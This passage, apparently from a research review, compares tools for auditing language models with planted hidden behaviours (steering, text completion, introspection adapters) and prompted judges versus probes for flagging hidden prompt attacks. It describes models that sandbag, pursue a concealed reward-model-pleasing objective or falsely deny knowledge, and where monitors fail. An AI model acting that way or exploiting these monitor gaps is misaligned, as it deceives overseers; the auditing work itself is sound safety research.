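| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with varied openings | 51.6% |
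| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent investigated problems that didn't exist. The best tool gave the model the beginning of a text, without any chat formatting, and let it continue. This worked on 87% and 83% of attempts with the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall average was 58%, so the success rate for models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. The tool probably worked better on the models trained on documents because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce more of them.

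How well the other tools worked also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and evasive answers, but 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and penalties. For the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, and slightly lowered it on models trained with penalties. They sometimes helped a lot with particular behaviours. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

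These success rates provide little information about false positives, because wrong guesses are not penalised if one of the ten is right, and every model has a planted behaviour to find. An auditor examining a real model would not know whether there was anything to find, so tests on models without planted behaviours would also be useful.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

Pooled training can also use many models instead of many environments. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour. They trained their main adapter on 598 models from six groups.

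None of the AuditBench models were in the training data. An agent using the adapter succeeded on them 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. The advantage may be smaller than six percentage points, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text completion.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of Marks and colleagues' model. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with only two without it, but it never reported the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models. Each model used to train the adapter had only one planted behaviour, so the adapter may never have learned to look for a common cause. An auditor using this kind of detector may still have to work out the objective, even when the detector reveals many of the behaviours it produces.

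The adapter's reports also need to be compared with its reports on models without the behaviour. Sandbagging appeared in 33% of its answers about two models that sandbagged, and in 15.8% of its answers about similar models that didn't. It was less sensitive to behaviours already in the base model when the adapter's training began. Two such behaviours appeared in its reports 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. A different base model would need a new adapter and a new collection of fine-tuned models to train it on.

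### Judges that need no training

A prompted judge is a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether it matches a written description. It needs no training examples, and adapting it to a new environment may require only a new description. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error in the comparison with Kramár and colleagues' probes, without training for the task. Domain shift can still affect judges. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of attacks in long prompts.

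Judges also cost over 10,000 times as much to run as probes, so Kramár and colleagues, like McKenzie and colleagues, sent a judge only the prompts with inconclusive probe scores. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or the judge alone, though the margins of error were wide.

A judge that answers yes or no still has a threshold, which depends on the wording of its instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four differently worded instructions for finding attacks hidden in material such as emails. The share of attacks it detected ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The most sensitive instructions asked the model to act as a security analyst, and with them the model flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

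Rewording the judge's instructions is a clumsy way to reach a target false positive rate, because nobody knows in advance what rate a new wording will give. Researchers could instead compare the judge's scores for "yes" and "no", as Bauer and colleagues did with oracles, which would give them a threshold to adjust. As with a probe, they would have to set that threshold on harmless runs from the new environment. A better threshold wouldn't help when the transcript lacks the necessary evidence, as when models in Liars' Bench falsely denied knowing an answer.
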